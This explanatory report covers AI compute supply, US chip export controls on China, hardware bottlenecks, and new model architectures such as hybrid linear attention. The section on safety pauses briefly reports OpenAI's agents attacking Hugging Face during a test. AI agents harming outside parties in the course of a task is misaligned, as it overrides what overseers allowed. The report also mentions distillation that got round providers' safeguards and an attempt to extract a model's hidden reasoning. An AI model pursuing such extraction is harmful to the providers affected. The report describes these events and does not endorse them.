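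Moonshot's longer interval is a conditional forecast, though headlines can make it sound like an existing delay. The two on-the-record statements are vaguer than the anonymous ones and come from large companies with other income, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot need regular releases to attract investors.

Companies that only build applications have noticed little effect from the chip restrictions so far. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, told AFP that few of these companies train their own models, and that the ones that do don't need the most powerful chips.

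### Did the chip rules cause the delays?

The November rule can't have caused most of the compute shortage that companies had already experienced, because it had been in force for a week when Reuters published its story, and existing providers still had almost three months to get licences. Moonshot's users were already complaining in July 2025 that Kimi K2 was extremely slow. The company suspended new subscriptions in July 2026, shortly after releasing Kimi K3, and apologised in October for limiting usage again. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Journal* that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

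The earlier controls probably contributed to that shortage, but so did Chinese companies' smaller budgets. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's four major companies. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the compute gap would therefore exist even without export controls. But Chinese companies may spend less because they have fewer good chips to buy.

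The best evidence that the controls hold back purchases is that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool. Companies sometimes ask for more than they expect to get, but a request of this size suggests that the largest Chinese firms had money for far more chips than they could obtain.

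The crackdown on distillation makes the November reports especially hard to interpret. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Reuters's sources, such safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot, which began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from its architecture, not distillation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can use a new architecture and also train on another model's answers.

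In principle, limits on distillation and the loss of rented compute should affect different stages of work. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who expects limits on distillation to slow post-training and therefore the smaller updates between flagships. A loss of rented compute should affect the large pre-training runs for new flagships, with a longer delay. Z.ai's case doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, but its flagship was late, partly because of the safeguards. However, flagships need post-training too, and a release date alone can't show which stage caused the delay.

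Almost everyone who describes these effects has a stake in them. Chinese executives can blame Washington for delays that have other causes, and Alibaba makes chips and would benefit from a move away from Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to portray distillation as important and their safeguards as effective. Public statements can also change quickly. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. In June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

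Stockpiles will delay the effect of the new rule and make it harder to see. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large reserves of Nvidia chips, and dealers are said to be holding many H200s in Hong Kong that China could let in. Middlemen may also find capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to the *Economist* article in Hindustan Times.

A better test will be possible in 2027, because developers depend on overseas compute to different degrees. Paul Triolo, a consultant Lin interviewed, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely on it more heavily. If the rule matters, their flagships should slip more after February than those of developers that train mostly in China. Safeguards against distillation should instead hurt whichever developers relied most on American models. The comparison may still leave a lot of doubt, because it would cover only a handful of companies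 with one or two flagships each.

### Can Chinese chips replace American ones?

Chinese developers have used domestic chips more for running models than for training them. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to use them, but the attempt failed and delayed the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Unnamed people told the *Journal* that DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that success would show that domestic chips can handle frontier training. Alibaba's chief executive has said publicly that the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

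Training is harder than running a finished model partly because one slow link or faulty chip can hold up thousands of other chips. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking many of them together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the links in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's and that common AI software supported them less well. DeepSeek's experience with slow connections on the H800 should help, but DeepSeek still had fast processors for training V3.

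If V5 works, it will show that a developer can train a strong model on Ascend chips, but not that China can make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the most powerful Ascend chip, the 950, has about half the performance of the four-year-old H100. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. At half an H100 each, they would match about 375,000 H100s, or little more than a third of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei put many of its latest chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is one of the largest in China but has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

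Other estimates also put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total computing power output in 2026 to be less than 4% of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4%, assuming a very generous 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, and expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1% to 2% of American capacity. These percentages have different denominators, but in each case Huawei's output would have to grow many times over to close the gap, while Nvidia keeps improving. Epoch AI expects an Nvidia chip to have about 17.5 times the on-paper performance of a Huawei chip by 2027.

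Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei most. CFR emphasises that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, lacks the advanced equipment to move beyond an older manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about quantity, calculating in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all of its suitable capacity to them. It expects production to meet a large domestic demand. Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be high-bandwidth memory, without which a processor is of little use for AI. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable. The December 2024 controls may have had their greatest effect on memory.

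Some Chinese companies that design their own chips had them made in foreign factories, which could certify for themselves that a chip didn't need a licence. The November rule limits this self-certification, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report that ChinaTalk cites. Designers that lose access to these factories would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

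The bank UBS forecasts that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A higher domestic share doesn't necessarily mean that China has more compute, because the share also rises when imports fall. Suppose China gets 4 units of compute from domestic chips and 6 from imports. If imports fall to 0.5 and domestic supply stays the same, the domestic share rises to 89%, but total compute falls by more than half.

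Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 are more informative because they estimate the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In the loose-policy scenario, Chinese companies can rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the strict-policy scenario, the US government enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US advantage in compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
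|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5x | 3x |
| Strict controls | 17x | 5x |

China's own production matters as much as US policy in these scenarios. Strict controls combined with rapid growth in Chinese production leave the same gap as loose controls combined with slow growth. The earlier formula, with g at 12, gives a lag of about 14 months for a 17-fold gap and about 8 months for a fivefold gap, before counting distillation.

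Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other critics argue that strict controls would speed up Chinese chip production by forcing companies to buy from domestic suppliers. Developers' reaction in November partly supports this, since Tencent and others plan to buy many more Chinese chips. But the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 and blocked the H200 while the United States was willing to sell them. It evidently wanted a domestic industry whether or not American chips were available, so looser controls would probably not have kept China dependent on Nvidia for long.

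## What limits the supply of hardware to the best-funded laboratories?

American laboratories can buy any chip on the market, but in 2026 even the richest couldn't get as much computing power as they wanted. Memory chips are the scarcest component, advanced processors may soon be as scarce, and new factories for either take years to build. Most of the evidence is about how fast the most advanced AI can improve.

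### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI tracks AI hardware through company accounts, satellite images and building permits. Its estimates imply these growth rates:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| World's total AI computing power | Since 2022 | 3.3x |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023–2025 | 4x |
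| Computing power of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3x |

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, about 6x, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after ChatGPT came out. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI can't yet distinguish that from a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's 3.3x growth figure for the total stock includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate.

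The leading laboratories have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power by then. It illustrates the limit with two companies that start with 20% of the total and grow 4x a year. If the total grows 3x a year, they have about 80% of it within five years. If it grows only 2.5x a year, they would need every AI chip in existence after about three and a half years. Well before that, either their growth has to slow or chip production has to speed up.

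The size of the largest single sites matters because bigger models are easier to train when the chips are in one place. In September 2024, the largest site was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had reached about 760,000, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts, but xAI's Colossus 2 has more computing power. Newer chips do more work per watt, which is also why the record for computing power has grown faster than the record for electricity.

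### Processors, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and a way to join them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, while SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the processor and memory by mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Designers can't make up for a shortage of one component with more of another.

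Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. Most of the other processors went into products such as phones and personal computers. AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they could gain little packaging or memory by outbidding other buyers, who used so little of either.

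Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased within about a year as TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. (A wafer is a silicon disc that carries many chips.)

Memory has become the tighter limit on chip supply. US export controls left more memory for American chip designers by closing the Chinese market, but the designers' newer chips need so much that they used nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the designers' component costs by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. It forecasts that the shortage will continue through 2027.

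SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030, because the newest production processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. The company told investors that its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). That claim includes orders still under negotiation, and signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

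SK hynix, with an operating margin of 80%, has good reason to tell investors that the shortage will last, but the agreements include deposits, which makes them stronger evidence than a forecast. The company says customers want more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can supply, though buyers may exaggerate their needs during a shortage. Some designers are switching from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8, according to an account of the call by 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK hynix thinks they want to spread a limited supply over more chips.

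The shortage also depends on how much risk suppliers will take. SK hynix expects its M15X factory to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that for later factories, the company plans to put up the buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages and add machines only as demand requires. This protects the company from a glut, but supply will lag if demand grows faster than expected.

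Processors could be the next bottleneck. AI designers are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, a newer manufacturing technology that phone makers also want. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already reported a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in March. AI companies can outbid other customers for only so long. If their demand doubled three times from 12% of 2025 capacity, they would need nearly all of that capacity.

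TSMC has responded with nearly 25 construction projects. On its earnings call in October 2026, it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which should begin mass production in the first half of 2028. It also said a factory in Arizona would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach even $60 billion. Once a factory is running, a processor still takes about 16 weeks to become part of a finished chip.

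These shortages limit growth but do not stop it. Shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled to about 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory is a binding constraint, since designers could immediately sell more chips if they had more of it, but its supply is still growing.

### Electricity and buildings

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that they take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, which is more power than San Diego uses on average. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI usually assumes that installing and connecting the equipment takes 150 days, from a finished roof to first operation. These times exclude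 work done before builders clear the land, such as finding a site and arranging a grid connection.

Sites with a large power connection and the necessary permits are scarce. Fluidstack, a cloud company that is arranging data centres for Anthropic, is using five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each from several developers. This lets it build in parallel instead of waiting for one developer to secure all the power.

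Electricity doesn't seem to be the tightest limit for the next year. SK hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while their investment grows by over 60%. Secured power may not be available immediately, and a memory supplier isn't the best source on electricity grids, but the forecast suggests that its customers expect to have enough power to run the chips.

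The outlook for 2028 is less clear. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of that year. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the electrical capacity of the largest site will have taken about 16 months to double, compared with 10 months recently. But a larger one could still appear, since builders can finish a site in under two years.

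### Can the laboratories pay for it?

The Information argues that capital is becoming a bigger bottleneck than compute. Its article, about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that financing is not a bottleneck for the leading laboratories. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Investors have since provided or committed nearly that much in loans, including $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

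The loans were possible because suppliers took on part of the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, will cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt, and 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that is unprotected and repaid last. Google gives similar support to the data centre loans.

Anthropic is a favourable example, since its annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026. Smaller cloud companies could find it harder to borrow, so both conclusions may be right. Those companies' difficulties would also affect the laboratories that rent from them.

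Finance could later limit everyone. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course, by the third quarter of that year, to be investing more than their operations earned. Once the laboratories have taken most of the world's AI chips, continuing to grow 4x a year would require total investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

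### Customers and researchers need the same chips

Laboratories use similar chips to serve customers, run experiments and train new models, so a surge in customer demand can leave less capacity for research. Anthropic's capacity fell behind demand in early 2026, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Some of its business customers switched to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They can lose money by buying too much or lose customers by buying too little.

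Usage limits mostly affect monthly subscriptions, because a person who uses a model ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same fee. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes a less visible form of rationing, in which ChatGPT sends easy questions to a quicker model and Anthropic gives users a smaller model by default.

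Anthropic also eased its shortage by spending more. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. In April 2026, it signed further deals with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Its quarterly spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. A laboratory with enough money can therefore get more chips quickly, but partly by taking them from others. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

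Serving customers can slow research even when a laboratory's total compute is growing fast. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025. If its total compute grows fourfold but customers' share rises from 50% to 70%, compute for research and training grows only 2.4-fold. But turning customers away loses revenue that helps to finance the next data centres. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added $6 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more compute.

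### How much would slower compute growth delay progress?

Whitfill and colleagues also used their model of time horizons to forecast how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. They assume that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens time horizons by the same proportion. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, so in the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

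They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported in the press in September 2025. On that forecast, compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows down. Milestones before the slowdown are hardly affected, while later ones slip by years:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
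| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The researchers also found weak evidence that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If it does, the delays are longer, at 7 years instead of 2 for one-week tasks. However, time horizons have recently doubled in less than the seven months seen in their data, so the milestones may arrive earlier than these dates either way.

Whitfill and colleagues didn't calculate what happens if algorithms progress independently of compute, but their equations make it possible. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and A algorithmic efficiency. Then

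growth of Y = 0.454 × (growth of C + growth of A)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. They estimate that A grows 3.5x a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.27. If time horizons double every seven months, compute must be growing about 3.9x a year, a rate of 1.35. Slowing compute then has these effects on the doubling time:

| Growth of compute | Algorithms depend on compute | Algorithms progress independently |
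|---|---|---|
| 3.9x a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2x a year (half the logarithmic rate) | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Horizons eventually stop growing | 14 to 15 months |

The delays shrink even more. When compute slows down, a developer falls short of the effective compute it would have had. In the original model, it can make up the shortfall only as fast as compute grows, but independent algorithmic progress would help to close the gap. If compute grows at logarithmic rate s during the slow years, then

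new delay = old delay × s / (s + 1.27)

If compute grows 1.5x a year, s is 0.41, and the four-year delay shrinks to about one year and the seven-year delay to 1.7 years. If compute grows 2x a year, the delays shrink to 1.4 and 2.5 years. So most of the forecast delay comes from the assumption that algorithms need more and more experiment compute.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress even when compute is fixed, but some efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, so those gains would slow along with compute. The timing is also uncertain. Redwood Research, which expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, guessed that AI progress would not slow until two to three years later. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress adjusts within months.

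### Data, practice tasks and safety pauses

A laboratory with plenty of chips and good methods can still run short of useful data. In early 2025, reported disappointing gains from larger pre-training runs were mostly attributed to a lack of good text. Redwood Research pointed out that more text of reasonable quality might instead have stopped helping much. The losses OpenAI publishes for its models have fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so data has not been a hard limit, though the figures don't show how much OpenAI had to spend on new data.

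If people have to write and check the practice tasks for reinforcement learning by hand, progress depends on how quickly companies can hire and train those people. If AI models can generate good tasks, compute is the limit again, because running the models takes chips. In 2025, Redwood Research didn't know which of these was closer to how OpenAI made the tasks for o3. It also thought that data bought from people shouldn't count as algorithmic progress, because a company can keep accumulating it by spending money and it can't be reduced to a few ideas.

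In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some training for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

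OpenAI's second pause, in late September, was broader and had no fixed end. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. More chips would not have ended this pause any sooner, though a company can use idle training chips to serve customers.

Long pauses in model development could eventually reduce the hardware supply as well. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, said that chipmakers would quickly be affected if laboratories slowed the development of new models, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Chipmakers might then build fewer factories, and laboratories that later wanted to speed up would have to wait for more to be built.

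## Does further progress need new architectures?

Almost every leading language model whose design is public is a Transformer or a close relative. People who say that AI needs a new architecture may mean that parts of the Transformer need improving, mainly to process long texts with less computation, or that a different kind of network has to replace it. Others think the problem is how AI systems learn, first from a fixed set of text and then from rewards for good answers. If they are right, a better network trained the same way would have the same limits.

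Researchers have tested the case for improving the Transformer experimentally, mostly on open models well behind the frontier. The dispute about learning concerns whether the frontier can keep advancing, and the evidence there is much less direct.

### What long texts cost

An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. That is 32 million for 8,000 tokens and 8.2 billion for 128,000, or 256 times as many comparisons for a text 16 times as long. A method whose computation grows in proportion to length would do only 16 times as much work.

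The whole model's computation rises less steeply than attention's, because the rest of the network does the same work for every token. A standard design with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers representing each token performs about 14 billion operations per token on its parameters. Attention's comparisons add an average of 2 billion per token in an 8,000-token text and 34 billion in a 128,000-token one, so processing the longer text takes about 47 times as much computation. Replacing attention with a more efficient method could therefore save at most 13% of the computation at the shorter length and 70% at the longer one.

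Memory is often the bigger problem when the model is running, since the cache of keys and values grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, worked out what one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has to store:

| Type of layer | Memory per layer |
|---|---|
| Full attention, 32,000 tokens | 512 MB |
| Full attention with shared keys and values, 32,000 tokens | 128 MB |
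| Attention to the latest 4,096 tokens only | 16 MB |
| Gated DeltaNet, any length | 1 MB |

### Reading selectively or keeping a summary

Sparse attention still compares tokens with each other, but makes fewer comparisons. The third row of the table shows a simple version, in which the layer can't use anything older than its window. DeepSeek's version can pick its 2,048 tokens from anywhere in the text, but if the quick scoring step scores a relevant token too low, the layer leaves it out.

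Linear attention and state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, drop the comparisons between tokens. They read a text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, which makes them recurrent networks, like the old LSTM. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention layer working with d numbers per token is equivalent to a recurrent layer with a memory of d² + d numbers. With 128 numbers per token, the memory holds 16,512 numbers, however long the text is.

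Gated DeltaNet, in the last row of the table, shows how such a memory works. For each token the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, then updates its memory S:

S(new) = S(old) × α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

output = S(new) × q

I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged. The factor α, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the memory a little. The term with β changes whatever the layer has stored under the key k, and vkᵀ writes the new value there. Multiplying by q looks up stored content. Because β also lies between 0 and 1, the β term multiplies the old content under k by a number between −1 and 1. The original design used β instead of 2β and could only shrink that content. With 2β, the layer can also reverse its sign.

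Flipping switches matters for state tracking, such as following which of several boxes holds a coin through a long series of swaps. Each step depends on the one before, but a Transformer processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. According to theoretical work cited by Merrill and colleagues, it therefore can't track state reliably over arbitrarily long sequences. A reasoning model can partly get around this limit by writing down the coin's position after each swap.

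Recurrent layers have poor recall because their memory is small. A layer that can store 16,512 numbers can't reproduce a long list of names and telephone numbers exactly, whereas full attention can look back at the list. Hybrids therefore mix the two. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, that mixed linear and full attention in various proportions. The mix hardly affected general language modelling, but recall improved markedly with more full attention, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. The study recommends three to six linear layers for each full one.

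That result also shows that a developer who judged new designs only by how well they predict text could remove nearly all the attention and not notice that the model had lost its ability to look things up.

### How much compute do the alternatives save?

The best comparison of a hybrid with a Transformer at a useful size comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet. They kept the training as similar as they could and used up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Both models trained at about the same speed, so the hybrid also used compute about 1.5 and 2 times as efficiently on these two measures.

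At 3x a year, that is five to seven months of algorithmic progress. It's a large gain for one change, and larger than it looks, because the layers the team removed were already the kind that saves compute by attending to only 4,096 tokens.

After the main training stage, the hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 in mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, but behind in code and general question answering. After a second stage on selected data, it led in every category of the team's standard tests, but that comparison is less controlled because the team doubled the batch size and merged two runs. On a test of finding information in 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When both models used the same method to extend the length of text they could handle, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of its 14-point lead came from using a different extension method. At 4,000 tokens,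 the hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3.

Merrill and colleagues also trained hybrids and Transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to see whether the advantage grows with scale. They fitted the same kind of scaling law as Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the part of the loss due to limited data is B/D^β. (This β is a scaling exponent, unrelated to the one in the memory rule.) The exponents were statistically indistinguishable between the two designs. When the team fixed all exponents at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To bring this term down to a given level, the Transformer needs

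(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much data. Like the smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017, the hybrid seems to multiply efficiency by a roughly constant factor. It doesn't give the steeper improvement that the Transformer had over the LSTM. The paper does project token savings that rise from 1.3x at 1 billion parameters to 1.9x at 70 billion, but that is an extrapolation. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the uncertainty in the predicted difference in loss includes zero.

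The researchers have a theory for why better state tracking should help on a test like MMLU. They suppose that text contains a huge number of small tasks, most of them rare, and that a model learns each one once it has seen enough examples. A network that can't represent some of these tasks either never learns them or wastes parameters on a poor approximation. A more expressive network learns more from the same text, but the rare tasks stay rare, so the rate of improvement with scale doesn't change. The theory fits the measured exponents, but it is still a hypothesis because nobody has identified the tasks.

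Some evidence also supports dropping attention completely. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, kept its advantage over the Transformer across 672 training runs and almost five orders of magnitude of compute. They attributed the advantage to model size. xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to one another, so the same total compute can train a larger model, and compute-optimal models of either design reached about the same loss at the same size. Given 16,000 tokens to read, xLSTM also took 30–50% less time to begin its answer. But the study measured model quality only by loss, which does not reveal poor recall. Its Transformers were plain Llama 2 designs without mixture of experts, and three of its five authors work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

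Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than is best for the training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This practice may also reduce the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models. *Complex KDA* (2026) observed that the advantage shrank in small models trained this way, although the fitted exponents didn't clearly show it. The Olmo hybrid kept its lead with about 850 tokens per parameter, some forty times the Chinchilla ratio, so the effect may be confined to small models. Beck and colleagues didn't find the effect in xLSTM either.

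There is good evidence that replacing most attention layers saves compute, but little evidence that replacing all of them is wise. No published comparison has used models close to the size of a frontier model.

### What Moonshot and Z.ai claim

Chinese developers have gone ahead with new architectures anyway. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes this as a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on a model with 48 billion parameters, claimed that combining Kimi Delta Attention with full attention beat full attention alone in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. K3 has almost sixty times as many parameters as that model.

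In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot claims that K3 improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5x over Kimi K2. The figure covers the new layers, a sparser mixture of experts that uses 16 of 896 experts, and better data and training methods, so it can't be the gain from architecture alone. Even if the figure is accurate, a 2.5x gain in the year since K2 is no faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. Moonshot also concedes that K3 trails the best closed models.

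In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka points out that nearly all of K3's new parts make the model cheaper to run. The exception lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, which improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which replaces the remaining 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. At the end of a million-token text, those layers in K3 compare each new token with 24 million stored positions in total. In K3.1 Pro they compare it with about 49,000, after a scoring step that selects those positions and takes less computation than full attention.

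Z.ai has used Moonshot's layers too. Its GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 of them and 11 sparse-attention layers, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, calls it the first open frontier model to combine the two kinds. Published architectures evidently spread between rivals within months, so a developer that invents one gains only a short lead unless it keeps the design secret.

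Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, uses what the company calls a Loop Transformer. The model sends each token through 28 of its layers twice, so the second pass can refine the results of the first. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company published no full benchmark tables, and nobody outside the company could check the claim at launch because the model's parameters weren't yet available.

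The same article reports that Z.ai found looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same compute, which counts against looping as a replacement for the ordinary Transformer. Z.ai therefore adapted a finished model, GLM-5. In a controlled test with 30 billion parameters, this brought a noticeable improvement for about 10% more training compute. The second pass also adds computation every time the model runs. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledges another problem, a tendency to reason for too long.

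### The dispute about scaling

Many prominent critics of today's AI doubt that a system of any size can become generally intelligent by learning from text and rewards. They are not much concerned with the attention mechanism.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed an alternative to language models, which learn to predict words. He wants a system to learn a world model, which predicts how the system's actions would change a situation, so that it can test plans before choosing one. He argues that it should predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel of a video, because most details are unpredictable and irrelevant. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is an early example. It learned from over a million hours of video and, after training on 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan simple pick-and-place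 movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It uses Transformers, which shows that changing the method of learning doesn't require changing the network architecture.

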